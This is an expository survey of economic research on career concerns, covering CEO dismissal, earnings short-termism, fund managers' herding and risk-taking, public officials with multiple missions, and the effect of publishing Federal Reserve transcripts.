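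Geelen and Hajda nevertheless predict that the link between performance and dismissal weakens with tenure, because the board in their model learns about a possible successor while the current executive is still in charge. Its decision therefore depends on its estimates of both people's ability. The board also has less reason to study the successor when the current executive is doing well, which can leave the most successful companies unprepared for a sudden departure.

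The simple comparison can change considerably from year to year. According to OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025), which summarises research by The Conference Board and others, 18% of S&P 500 companies in the bottom quarter for shareholder returns changed their chief executive in 2024, compared with 7% of the rest. In 2025 the rates were 14% and 12%. These figures cover all departures, including retirements. A quarter of the index is only about 125 companies, so the fall from 18% to 14% is about five people. The gap narrowed mainly because more executives left the better-performing companies, which is not evidence that boards became more tolerant of failure.

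### Ability, bargaining power and a changing job

A board trying to judge ability should allow for luck that affects a whole industry. Gibbons and Murphy (1989), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, found that boards do so at least in part. For a given company result, executives were less likely to keep their jobs if the industry and the market had done well. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 1,590 departures from 1993 to 2001 and found that boards do not fully allow for this luck. Forced departures became about 50% more likely when the part of performance due to the industry fell from its 75th to its 25th percentile.

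Boards may be blaming executives for bad luck, but a downturn can also change the job. A retail executive who was good at opening shops may be the wrong person to close them, even if her talents haven't changed. Jenter and Lewellen define ability to include the match between executive and company, so their "shocks to ability" cover both this case and changes in the executive herself. Departure data alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

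Pay data are similarly hard to interpret as evidence of bargaining power. In Holmström's model, good and bad news about ability both pass fully into wages. Taylor estimated a learning model from chief executives' pay and found, according to Hermalin and Weisbach, that executives capture about half of the gain in company value from good news about them and bear almost none of the loss from bad news. Powerful executives might secure such terms, but a board might also offer the same terms to protect a cautious executive from risk while matching offers from other firms.

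Boards may even dismiss executives without having learned anything about their ability, because the threat of dismissal makes executives work harder. Hermalin and Weisbach explain why the share price can't show whether a board has found that someone else would do better or is only carrying out a threat. A dismissal based on learning should raise the price because the company gets a better executive, but it can lower the price by revealing bad news that only the board knew. A dismissal that only carries out a threat should lower the price because the company pays for a replacement who is no better, but it can raise the price by showing that the board is tougher than investors thought.

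### Borrowing from future earnings

In the 1980s, critics accused American managers of sacrificing the long run for the next quarter's results. This puzzled economists, because if investors value a company correctly, damaging its future should lower its share price today. In 1989, Jeremy Stein used a signal-jamming model to show that managers can behave this way even when investors are not fooled.

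In Hermalin and Weisbach's simplified version, a manager can raise this year's earnings at the company's later expense, for example by giving customers overly generous credit. Investors see the earnings but not how he achieved them. He cares about today's share price because he holds shares and may have to sell them before the cost appears.

Suppose the company is worth $100 million on average if the manager does no borrowing of this kind, and raising earnings by $x$ million destroys $x^2/20$ million of value. Investors raise their valuation by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above what they expected, and the manager is equally likely to sell early or stay. He borrows $5 million, because at that point another dollar of earnings would add 50 cents to the share value if he sells and cost 50 cents if he stays.

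| Borrowing investors expect | Actual borrowing | Market value today | True value | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 5 | 102.5 | 98.75 | 100.625 |
| 5 | 5 | 98.75 | 98.75 | 98.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 96.25 | 100 | 98.125 |

All amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column shows what the manager cares about. He would gain by borrowing if investors trusted him not to, so they expect him to borrow. Once they expect $5 million of borrowing, he would be worse off if he stopped, just as Holmström's manager would be if he were idle. The market values the company correctly, but the borrowing still wastes $1.25 million.

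If the chance of an early sale were one in four, he would borrow only about $1.7 million, and if he could commit never to sell early, he would borrow nothing. Paying managers in shares can make the problem worse when they can sell the shares soon. More accurate earnings reports also increase the borrowing, because investors react more strongly to each dollar of reported earnings. In Holmström's model, the same reaction led managers to make useful effort.

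Hermalin and Weisbach report that a majority of the financial executives surveyed by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet short-term earnings targets. This supports Stein's account of how managers behave, though what executives say they would do does not show how much value companies lose.

Evidence conflicts on whether chief executives cut investment in their final years. Dechow and Sloan found that companies cut research and development spending towards the end of a chief executive's tenure, but cut it less when the executive owned more shares. Murphy and Gibbons (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected to find such cuts but found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in the final years.

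Hermalin and Weisbach consider a study by Edmans and co-authors the most direct test. It uses the dates when executives become free to sell shares they received as pay. Companies set these dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on a particular quarter's investment opportunities. In quarters when chief executives could sell a large amount, growth in research and capital spending fell substantially, while companies' earnings guidance and analysts' forecasts became more positive. The finding fits Stein's mechanism well, but it concerns the wish for a high share price at a particular time, which an executive could have even if nobody doubted his ability.

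## Fund managers: caution, imitation and risk-taking when behind

When a manager's main task is choosing investments, each choice also tests his judgement. Holmström used this in his 1982 article to explain why firms worry about how their managers take risks. A large company can easily bear the risk of its investments, so it could pay its manager a constant wage and ask him to act in its interest, except that competition for managers who look talented makes a constant wage impossible. The company therefore cares what a project will earn, while the manager cares how much the result will reveal about him. This is why the risk-averse manager in an earlier example hid a profitable project.

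The argument also holds when the manager doesn't dislike risk. In Holmström's next example, the manager is indifferent to risk but can't prove what he knows. A project gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. If he is untalented, it succeeds half the time. If he is talented, it succeeds with probability $s$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only he sees $s$, and nobody, including him, knows whether he is talented. The company wants him to invest whenever $s$ is above 0.5.

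Suppose the market thinks he is equally likely to be talented or not, and expects him to do what the company wants. The average $s$ among the projects he undertakes is then 0.75, so success raises the market's belief in his talent to 0.60 and failure lowers it to 0.33. If his project has an $s$ barely above 0.5, he is about equally likely to succeed or fail, which gives an expected belief of 0.47. That belief stays at 0.50 if he doesn't invest, so he doesn't. He gains from investing only if $s$ is above 0.75, the average the market expects. But once the market expects a cut-off of 0.75, that average rises to 0.875, and so does the $s$ he needs. The cut-off keeps rising until he never invests.

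Holmström gave several reasons why the problem may be milder in practice. Talented managers may find better projects on average, so investing is a good sign. A manager who privately knows that the market undervalues him will welcome a test of his ability. Pay may also rise faster than perceived talent, which makes a gamble on reputation attractive. Holmström suggested that stock options might help, since they reward success without punishing failure.

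### Being ahead or behind

A manager's willingness to take risks depends heavily on how he is doing against the market at the time. Suppose a fund company dismisses any manager who ends the year more than 2 percentage points behind the market. Late in the year, a manager who is 1 point ahead finds a bet that is equally likely to add 6 points or subtract 4. He will keep his job if he declines it, but taking it would leave him either 7 points ahead or 3 behind, with a 50% chance of dismissal. Investors would gain 1 point on average from the bet, but he declines it because finishing 7 points ahead would make his job no safer than finishing 1 point ahead.

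Another manager is 5 points behind and is certain to lose his job if he stays there. He can find only a bad bet, which is equally likely to add 4 points, leaving him 1 behind, or subtract 6, leaving him 11 behind. He would keep his job if he finished 1 point behind, so the bet gives him a 50% chance of survival. He takes it, although it lowers investors' returns by 1 point on average. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

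Managers become cautious when their reward falls more steeply for bad results than it rises for good ones (a concave reward), and take risks when it rises more steeply than it falls (a convex reward). The same manager can face both kinds of reward in one year.

### Copying to look able

A manager can also protect his reputation by doing what other managers do. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore their own useful information. Their model has two managers, who decide in turn whether to invest in the same kind of project. Each has a private signal, good or bad, about whether the project will be profitable. The second manager sees the first one's decision but not his signal. Afterwards everyone learns whether the project was worth doing, and the market revises its opinion of both managers.

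The result depends on several assumptions. The managers care only about their reputations and don't know their own ability. Able managers receive informative signals, while unable managers receive noise. Two able managers receive the same signal because they see what *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) calls "a piece of the same truth". Good signals are equally common among able and unable managers, so a signal alone is not evidence of its recipient's ability.

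For example, suppose half of managers are able, able managers' signals are right 80% of the time, and the project is as likely to be good as bad. The first manager does best by following his signal. Suppose his signal is bad and he declines, while the second manager's signal is good. The two signals cancel out, so the second manager again thinks the project equally likely to be good or bad. If the market expects him to act on his own signal, it will afterwards believe that he is able with these probabilities:

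| Second manager's choice | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Different from the first manager's | 0.53 | 0.13 |

A manager's reputation is always better if he is right than if he is wrong, but in both columns it is also better if he agrees with the other manager, because two able managers would have agreed. If both are wrong, the market blames each of them less, because the project may have misled able managers too. His expected reputation is 0.56 if he copies and 0.33 if he doesn't, so he copies. The market anticipates this, learns nothing from his choice and leaves its estimate at 0.50. Breaking away still puts his reputation at risk, because the market would conclude that his signal had differed.

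Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to make correlated errors. If the signals were independent once the project's quality was known, the second manager in the example would expect a reputation of 0.45 whichever way he chose, so he would lose nothing by being honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original article, pointed out that the two reputations are equal only because signals are assumed to reveal nothing about ability, which in this example requires the project to start with exactly even odds.

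If the project instead has a 60% chance of being good, the tie disappears. Suppose the first manager has a good signal and invests, and the second has a bad one. The two signals cancel, so the second manager still puts the chance of a good project at 60%. Investing is now more likely to prove right, and it gives him an expected reputation of 0.48, compared with 0.42 for declining. He therefore copies the first manager, even though their signals are independent. If a good project gains 1 and a bad one loses 2, the first manager's investment gains 0.21 on average, while the second manager's loses 0.20.

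The objection makes Scharfstein and Stein's conclusion more general, since herding needs fewer conditions than they believed. But Ottaviani and Sørensen also found cases in which correlation matters. A manager who has reason to think himself able may want to show it by disagreeing. If some managers in the original example with even odds privately learn that they are promising, the second manager stops copying once a promising manager has at least a 55% chance of being able with independent signals, or 67% with correlated ones. Between those figures, he copies only if able managers tend to make the same mistakes. Where managers stop copying, some unpromising ones contradict their predecessor just to look confident, a behavior called anti-herding.

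Investors with no reputation to protect also copy one another, because other people's choices contain information. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe a line of investors who each have a private signal and see all earlier decisions. Once those who have invested outnumber those who have declined by two, everyone later in the line invests regardless of their own signal. If signals are right only 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 43% of the time. Bikhchandani and Sharma also warn that investors may move together only because they have all seen the same news, such as a rise in interest rates. Trading records rarely show why investors moved together.

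### What happens to young fund managers who fall behind

Mutual funds offer unusually good evidence on careers, because outsiders can see a manager's returns, much of his portfolio and when he leaves. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 people who were each running an American mutual fund alone when 1992, 1993 or 1994 began. All the funds invested for growth, and some also sought income. This gave 1,320 observations, each covering one manager at one fund for one year.

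In 242 of these observations, the manager left or the fund disappeared. Chevalier and Ellison count 38 of these cases as promotions because the manager was soon running more money elsewhere. They count the other 204, about 15.5% of all observations, as terminations because the manager was running less money or no longer appeared in the data, though some of these managers probably left by choice. The 98 managers who no longer appeared had the worst results, and only four of them were over 60, so few were ordinary retirements.

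Chevalier and Ellison measured performance as the fund's return beyond what its exposure to the stock market would predict. Performance 10 percentage points worse raised the chance of termination by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 for a manager ten years younger. The previous year's performance had a smaller effect, and performance the year before that had no clear effect.

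The relationship was also lopsided for managers under 45. Trailing the market by one point raised their chance of termination by about 1.7 points, while beating it by one point lowered the chance by only 0.3. An even bet to gain or lose 10 points would therefore raise a young manager's chance of termination by about 7 points on average. For managers of 45 and over, the two effects were 0.2 and 0.4, too close to tell apart, so the same bet would hardly change their chance of termination.

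Fund managers were not judged on results alone. In 1996, Jeff Vinik left Fidelity's Magellan fund after the press criticised his concentration in technology shares and his later move into cash and bonds, although his overall record was outstanding. To test whether this was typical, Chevalier and Ellison measured how far each portfolio differed from the average for its type of fund. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in a manager's chance of termination when the portfolio was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between funds) further from that average and performance was the same.

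| Manager | Mix of industries | Level of fund-specific risk | Exposure to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, behind the market | +4.5 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| Aged 35, ahead of the market | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Aged 45, behind the market | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Aged 45, ahead of the market | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Only the figures of 4.5, 5.5 and 2.7 are clearly different from zero. They suggest that failure is more dangerous for managers with unusual portfolios, especially young managers, as we would expect if managers who fail together share the blame.

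Younger managers behaved as if they knew this. In 1,835 observations from 1992 to 1995, a manager ten years older than average took about 7% more fund-specific risk, meaning variation in returns that market movements don't explain. A manager ten years younger than average was about 11% closer to the typical industry mix and market exposure, and 12% closer to the typical level of fund-specific risk. Promotions gave young managers some reason to be different, since those who beat the market with an unusual mix of industries had a slightly better chance of a bigger job. But promotions were rare, occurring in under 3% of observations.

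The age pattern counts against a rival model by Prendergast and Stole, in which young managers act boldly to show that they have precise information. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that real fund managers don't do this because they start out knowing too little about their own ability. Studies of forecasters have also found caution among the young.

The evidence is weaker on why companies punish managers for unusual portfolios. A company that sells a growth fund has implicitly promised investors a certain style, so it may dismiss a manager for breaking that promise without concluding that he lacks ability. It may also replace managers mainly to please investors. Chevalier and Ellison estimated that replacing a manager after a bad year roughly halved the resulting outflow of investors' money, though the estimate was less certain when they allowed for companies choosing when to replace managers.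 A young manager has reason to be cautious in any of these cases. But the figures measure distance from the average portfolio, so they aren't direct evidence that managers watch and copy one another.

### Investors' money and the mid-year losers

The fund company has an interest in gambles that might get a young manager fired. It usually charges a fixed percentage of the money it manages, so it earns more when new money arrives. Suppose a fund that beats the market by 10 points grows by 40% from new money, one that matches the market grows by 5%, and one that trails by 10 points shrinks by 10%. A fund with an equal chance of beating the market or trailing it by 10 points would then grow by 15% on average, three times as much as if it matched the market.

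In *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, Chevalier and Ellison (1995, published in 1997) estimated how investors' money responded to returns at growth funds and growth and income funds between 1982 and 1992. They used the shape of this response to work out whether a fund would attract more money by taking more or less risk, given its return so far that year. They compared the funds' shareholdings in September and December and found that funds changed their risk in the direction that would attract money. According to Dasgupta and Prat (2006), in *Financial equilibrium with career concerns*, recently established funds had a measurable incentive to make their returns more variable.

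New funds have the most to gain from high returns, partly because investors know little about them. In Chevalier and Ellison's later data from the 1990s, an extra percentage point of return raised the following year's growth in assets by about 7 percentage points for the newest funds and about 2 for funds more than nine years old.

Economists have compared the fund industry to an annual tournament because investors pay so much attention to calendar-year rankings. Brown, Harlow and Starks reported in 1996 that managers who were behind at mid-year tended to take more risk later in the year. Other studies have found that this depends on the period. *Compensation incentives and risk taking behavior*, a Federal Reserve paper on funds from 1976 to 1993, found excess risk-taking by losing managers early in the sample but not later. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* found that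 poor performers raised their risk towards the end of the year before 2000 but not after. It links the change to a less convex relationship between a fund's performance and the money investors put in or take out.

The two studies disagree about when the gambling stopped, and neither fits easily with the dismissal figures from 1992 to 1994. Judging by those figures, a young manager who is behind has no reason to gamble. If he trails the market by 5 percentage points, his chance of dismissal is about 9 points higher than if he had matched it. An even bet to gain or lose 10 points would raise that difference to about 12 points, because falling further behind would still increase his risk of dismissal. The average young manager in the data was therefore unlike the one in the worked example, who gambled because he had nothing left to lose. Mid-year gambling is more likely to come from the wish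 to attract investors' money than from fear of dismissal, at least among managers who are only a little behind.

*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk-Taking* combines both incentives in one model and predicts a roughly U-shaped relation between performance and risk-taking, which data from a large sample of managers support. Managers far behind or far ahead of their peers increase their risk relative to others, while those in the middle are more cautious. Managers far ahead are in little danger of dismissal, so they can take risks to attract new money. The study also finds, as Chevalier and Ellison did, that younger managers, whose jobs are less secure, take less relative risk.

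The U-shape explains how caution and gambling can exist in the same industry, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. It implies that winning managers increase risk, whereas in a simple tournament leaders should protect their lead. The Federal Reserve paper found that winning managers did reduce risk towards the end of the year in the later part of its sample.

### Trading to avoid looking ignorant

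Institutions held 7% of the shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 1950 and about 50% in 2002, so their managers' career concerns could affect the whole market. Prices are fixed in Scharfstein and Stein's model, but Dasgupta and Prat let prices respond to trading and found that concern for reputation can make managers trade too much.

In Dasgupta and Prat's basic model, an asset will be worth 0 or 1 with equal chances, and only good managers know which. Dealers protect themselves against informed customers by selling at, say, 0.60 and buying at 0.40. A manager who knows nothing therefore loses 0.10 per trade on average and would do better not to trade. But if he doesn't trade, his investors can tell that he had no information, and they replace him. So he buys or sells at random, which Dasgupta and Prat call churning. Half the time he is lucky and looks like an informed manager. If one manager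 in five is good, a profit raises investors' belief that he is good from 20% to 33%, and he keeps his job.

Doing nothing hurts the manager's career as much as losing money, so he has no reason to settle for an average result. In this example, career concerns raise the share of new managers who trade from a fifth to all of them. The increase in trading is largest where informed managers are rarest. Dasgupta and Prat offer this as a partial answer to the old puzzle of why people trade financial assets far more than standard theory can easily explain.

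Herding should affect prices too, though probably not those of individual shares. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that managers seldom learn about each other's trades in a particular company soon enough to copy them, so herding is more likely across an industry or a country. Dasgupta and Prat showed that career concerns can stop prices from reflecting what managers know and leave assets persistently mispriced. In Guerrieri and Kondor's model, managers demand an extra return on risky bonds because they could lose their jobs after a default, and this premium grows in bad times.

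### Short-term strategies as a quick test

Holmström's manager avoids being tested, but a new manager who can leave the industry if she does badly may want to be tested as soon as possible. Suppose she is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and running a fund for the rest of her career would earn her 10 if she is skilled and lose her 6 if she isn't. If she never finds out which she is, she can expect 2. If she finds out at once and leaves if she is unskilled, she can expect 5, so she would give up as much as 3 to find out at once.

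van Binsbergen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Career Concerns, Short-Termism, and Real Options*, apply this idea to the choice between investments that pay off quickly and those that take longer. Quick ones reveal skill sooner, so new managers crowd into them and compete away the profits. Experienced managers with good reputations move to slower investments, which are less crowded. Fitting the model to American data, van Binsbergen and colleagues put the value of faster learning to a new manager at about $4.9 million a quarter. The investments themselves are worth far less to her, about $0.09 million a quarter for short-term strategies and $0.57 million for long-term ones. These estimates depend on the model, but 59 years of fund data show the pattern it predicts. Newer managers trade more than older ones, and funds with high turnover add almost no value, while those with low turnover add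 much more.

Newer managers would also trade more if they were churning to hide their ignorance, as Dasgupta and Prat suggest. Investors' behaviour gives some reason to prefer the learning explanation. As a fund gets older, the flow of investors' money responds less to its results, and this response fades faster at high-turnover funds, as it should if frequent trading lets investors judge managers sooner. The caution that Chevalier and Ellison found among young managers is harder to reconcile with a wish for early tests. Perhaps managers trade often but keep their portfolios close to those of their peers.

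## Public officials: unclear missions and published transcripts

Most public officials have several duties, some of which have no useful measure, whereas investors can judge a fund manager largely by one number. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, doubts that anyone could reliably measure how well the US State Department promotes the country's long-term security. Even with good measures, someone would have to weigh them against each other. The Environmental Protection Agency has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and what counts as reasonable depends on technology, unemployment and the state of the atmosphere. Comparable agencies are also scarce. For example, a national tax authority's closest counterparts are in other countries.

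Strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can cause harm. A tax collector whose pay depends on revenue has a reason to harass taxpayers. *Career Concerns and Multitasking* (Acemoglu 2024) cites a far worse case from Colombia, where soldiers with strong incentives to kill guerrillas murdered civilians and passed them off as guerrillas.

Governments therefore mostly pay fixed salaries, which leaves promotion, re-election and later jobs elsewhere as important reasons to do well. Tirole expects career concerns to matter at least as much in government as in private firms.

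### Several duties and one reputation

Suppose an official's duties all draw on the same ability, and the market (here her superiors and possible later employers) sees a separate result for each duty. Each result is the sum of her ability, her effort on that duty and independent noise. With $n$ duties, one more unit of effort on any of them raises the market's estimate of her ability by

$$\frac{\eta}{\tau+n\eta}.$$

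If the precisions are equal, this is 1/2 for one duty, 1/3 for two and 1/5 for four. Each result counts for less when there are more duties because the market also learns from the others, just as each additional year's result counts for less in a long career.

With the discount factor of 0.9 and the effort cost used earlier, her total effort falls from 0.45 with one duty to 0.30 with two and 0.18 with four. The market learns more about her from four results, but she has less reason to work. Total effort falls only because the duties compete for the same hours. If each duty had its own effort cost, she would put 0.18 into each of the four, or 0.72 in all.

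In this additive version, the official doesn't care how she divides her effort. Dewatripont and colleagues studied the choice between duties in a companion paper, *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999). Tirole had presented an early version of the argument in a 1992 lecture, in which talent shows only in the work to which an official gives her attention. His example is a Justice Department lawyer who tries to win as many cases as possible without considering whether they make economic sense. The economic quality of his cases then reveals little about his talent, so his superiors ignore it when they consider him for promotion, and he has no career reason to consider it either.

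In an earlier example, a manager's output was her ability times her effort, and the market's expectation about how hard she worked was self-fulfilling. When an official has two duties, the market's expectation about what she works on can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose again that mean ability is 2 and that ability and noise each have a variance of 1. The official has one unit of effort to divide between duties A and B.

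If the market expects her to put all her effort into A, each extra point of output on A raises its estimate of her competence by half a point, and it ignores her output on B. A unit of effort produces 2 points of output on average, so it raises her reputation by 1 point on A and by nothing on B. She therefore works only on A, and by the same reasoning she would have worked only on B if the market had expected that.

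She might also divide her effort equally. The market would then give each result a weight of one third, and a unit of effort would gain her 2/3 on either duty. Her incentive would be weaker than with a single mission, as Part II concludes more generally about agencies with several missions. The equal split is also fragile, because if she likes A even slightly better, she will put all her effort there and the market will learn to look only at A.

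In other cases, the equal split isn't possible in equilibrium. Suppose only able officials can succeed. An able official has a 90% chance of success on one duty by concentrating on it, or a 50% chance on each by dividing her effort. One success is enough to prove her ability, and dividing her effort gives her only a 75% chance of at least one, so she concentrates. She would divide her effort if the market took success on both duties as the main sign of ability.

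### When outsiders can't tell what the mission is

Outsiders may know that an official has concentrated on one duty without knowing which, a problem Tirole calls a fuzzy mission. The same problem arises when half of an agency's staff pursue one goal and half pursue another.

Suppose an official is equally likely to be able or not. On the duty she works at, she succeeds 80% of the time if she is able and 40% if she isn't. On the duty she neglects, she succeeds 30% of the time in either case. If outsiders know which duty she chose, success there raises the probability they assign to her being able from 0.5 to 0.67, and failure lowers it to 0.25, so her reputation is 0.42 higher if she succeeds than if she fails.

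Now suppose they think she is equally likely to have chosen either duty. If they see one success and one failure, they will suspect that the success came on the duty she worked at, but it may have been luck on the other one, so their belief rises only to 0.57. On average, success on her chosen duty is now worth about 0.25 to her, because she gets only part of the credit for success and part of the blame for failure. *The economics of career concerns, part II* likewise finds that a lack of focus does more harm when outsiders are uncertain which missions an agency is pursuing.

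### Real agencies and neglected duties

Part II concludes that a government agency with several missions receives less autonomy because its own incentives are weaker. It also concludes that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives. In the additive example, four officials with one duty each would supply 0.45 units of effort apiece, while one official with all four duties would supply 0.18 in total. Professional training, according to Part II, also gives an agency a sense of mission.

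Tirole illustrates the effect of professional training with the Federal Trade Commission, where the emphasis of a case depends on whether lawyers or economists handle it. He suggests that lawyers want to show their legal skill to law firms, while economists want to impress universities and consultancies. An official's profession can therefore determine which mission they follow, but that mission may not be the one the public needs.

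Many of Tirole's examples come from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who described American agencies in a 1989 book. Wilson found that clear goals worked well at the Social Security Administration, which had to pay benefits accurately and on time. A forceful leader could also set a mission. From 1898, Gifford Pinchot made the Forest Service manage forests, when it might otherwise have only studied them and taught people about their uses. But daily pressures can override an official mission. Prison officers are mainly concerned with controlling the inmates, whatever the official policy on rehabilitation or deterrence.

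Wilson's examples also show that a strong mission can lead officials to neglect other duties. He described diplomats with little interest in embassy security, intelligence officers who worried too little about counterintelligence and drug agents who played down improper prescriptions by doctors. Whether the extra effort is worth this neglect depends on how the duties combine. In the additive example, the official with two duties supplies 0.45 units of effort if the market looks only at one duty, and 0.15 on each if it looks at both and she divides her time equally. The narrow mission is better if the value to the public is the sum of the two results, but worse if the service is only as good as its weaker part, because one part gets no effort.

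Giving the neglected duty to a specialist should help, but only if someone rewards the specialist for doing it well. The US Navy had minesweepers, but in Wilson's account they got little support from admirals who had made their careers on aircraft carriers.

These examples fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because Tirole was already using Wilson's book to develop it. The prediction about autonomy is especially hard to judge from individual cases. Wilson noted that the director of the FBI met congressional committees more than eighteen times a year. Tirole also cites an estimate that the manager of an American weapons programme spends 30% to 50% of his time defending it inside the Defense Department and Congress. A test would need to compare oversight of agencies that have one mission with that of otherwise similar agencies that have several.

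Officials may not want a mission. Unlike Holmström's manager, a civil servant on a fixed pay scale gets nothing extra for the harder work that a mission brings. An official who knows she is able may still want one because it lets her prove herself, and less able colleagues may have to go along to avoid revealing their weakness. Tirole conjectures that officials' reluctance to take on missions could help explain why agencies sometimes refuse new tasks, although a well-known theory holds that bureaucrats try to make their agencies as large as possible. He admits that fear of closer oversight or a clash of cultures might explain these refusals better.

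### Watching decisions and watching results

*The wrong kind of transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes information about the results of an expert's decision from information about the decision itself, and shows that the second kind can do harm. So although a more accurate measure of output makes Holmström's manager work harder, letting the public see more is not always better.

Suppose an official must choose between a usual policy, which is right 70% of the time, and an unusual one, which is right the other 30%. Half of officials are able and always receive a correct signal about which policy is right. For the rest, the signal is no better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the officials, knows who is able. An official who follows her signal will be right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she always chooses the usual policy.

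If the public sees only what she chooses, she will choose the usual policy every time. Able officials receive a signal in favour of that policy 70% of the time, and less able officials only 50%. If the public expected her to follow her signal, its belief that she is able would rise to 0.58 after the usual choice and fall to 0.38 after the unusual one. Prat points out that such conformity leads to worse decisions and also prevents the public from telling able officials from less able ones, since both choose alike. Elected politicians face a similar temptation to do what voters already favour.

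If the public sees only whether the policy was right, a correct decision raises its belief that the official is able to 0.67, and a mistake lowers it to zero, since able officials never make mistakes. The official follows her signal because it gives her the best chance of being right. She would also follow it if the public saw both the choice and the result. More generally, Prat finds that transparency about choices and transparency about results complement each other, and derives the exact condition on experts' signals under which watching their actions does harm.

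The results of monetary policy take a long time to appear, and outsiders can't easily trace them to one person. A central banker's statements and votes are therefore a large part of the evidence about her ability.

### The Federal Reserve after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Its members are the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its twelve regional banks, though only twelve of the nineteen vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that no record of the tapes was kept once the minutes were written. In October 1993, when the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts of all those meetings still existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members expected the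 same for future meetings.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tested whether he was right, using the meetings from 1989 to 1997 and focusing on the nineteen people who were members when the news came out. They argue that, because of the five-year delay in publication, members would have been concerned mainly about their own reputations for expertise, not any immediate effect on financial markets.

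Each meeting had two main discussions. In the first, members presented their views of the economy, which they had usually prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. Hansen and colleagues expected members to prepare better for the first discussion (a discipline effect) and to agree more readily in the second (a conformity effect). They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a statistical method that groups words into topics to measure what each person talked about.

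After the change, the average member used 30% more words in the policy discussion and 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Meetings seem to have become more scripted, as Greenspan feared. However, the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short remarks, and the economy and fashions in monetary economics were changing at the same time.

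Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. In Holmström's model, reputation matters most to people the market knows least about, so publication should have affected newcomers more. They counted earlier jobs in the Federal Reserve system as experience, because rising through its ranks is already evidence of ability. The comparison also adjusts for each member's usual way of speaking.

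The table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the change. An asterisk marks figures not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on data | +24% | +6%* |
| Statements made | −6%* | −34% |
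| Questions asked | −3%* | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | −5%* | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

In the first discussion, newcomers cited more data and raised topics that others did not, as they would if they had prepared more thoroughly. In the second, they spoke less often, covered fewer topics and made remarks more like their colleagues'. A former president of the St. Louis bank had described the same pressure before the transcripts became public, saying that a young president with a career to make and a family to support opposes the governors more gently.

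Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found almost no significant effects. However, newcomers' use of numbers in the first discussion rose about as much in that test as in the original analysis, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The increases in time spent on data in the first discussion and in numbers used in the second are better evidence of discipline, because neither appeared in the 1990 test.

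The strongest evidence of conformity is the fall in statements and questions. The similarity figure comes from one of three measures, and the other two showed no clear change in the policy discussion. The chance of dissent is an estimate based on the topics a member discussed. When Hansen and colleagues used a direct record of members' voiced disagreements, newcomers again seemed to dissent less than veterans after the change, but the difference was not significant. An earlier study by Meade and Stasavage used that record and found that members as a whole disagreed with the chairman less often after 1993.

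To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by how well one member's choice of topics predicted what others talked about later. After the change, newcomers had more influence on the whole committee, and more on Greenspan from one meeting to the next. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. That may be right, but newcomers would also look more influential by this measure if they had become better at guessing what Greenspan would soon want to discuss. Greater influence also does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

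### Committees in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers know which committee members are able, what each one privately knew and which decision was right. In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) had pairs of subjects decide whether to carry out a risky project, while other subjects judged how likely each member of the pair was to be able.

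The design follows a model by Visser and Swank. The project loses money on average, so a committee should go ahead only if both members receive good signals. Able members' signals are always right, so conflicting signals prove that at least one member is not able. Outsiders never see the signals, but they know that a committee with conflicting signals should reject the project. Going ahead therefore makes the members look more able. If half of all members are able and committees decide correctly, the chance that a member is able is 0.60 after the committee goes ahead and 0.45 after it rejects the project. Members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes go ahead despite conflicting signals.

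The evaluators gave higher ratings to committees that went ahead, but committees whose pay depended on those ratings did not distort their decisions more often than the others. Members responded to opportunities to raise their pay, but less than the theory predicts.

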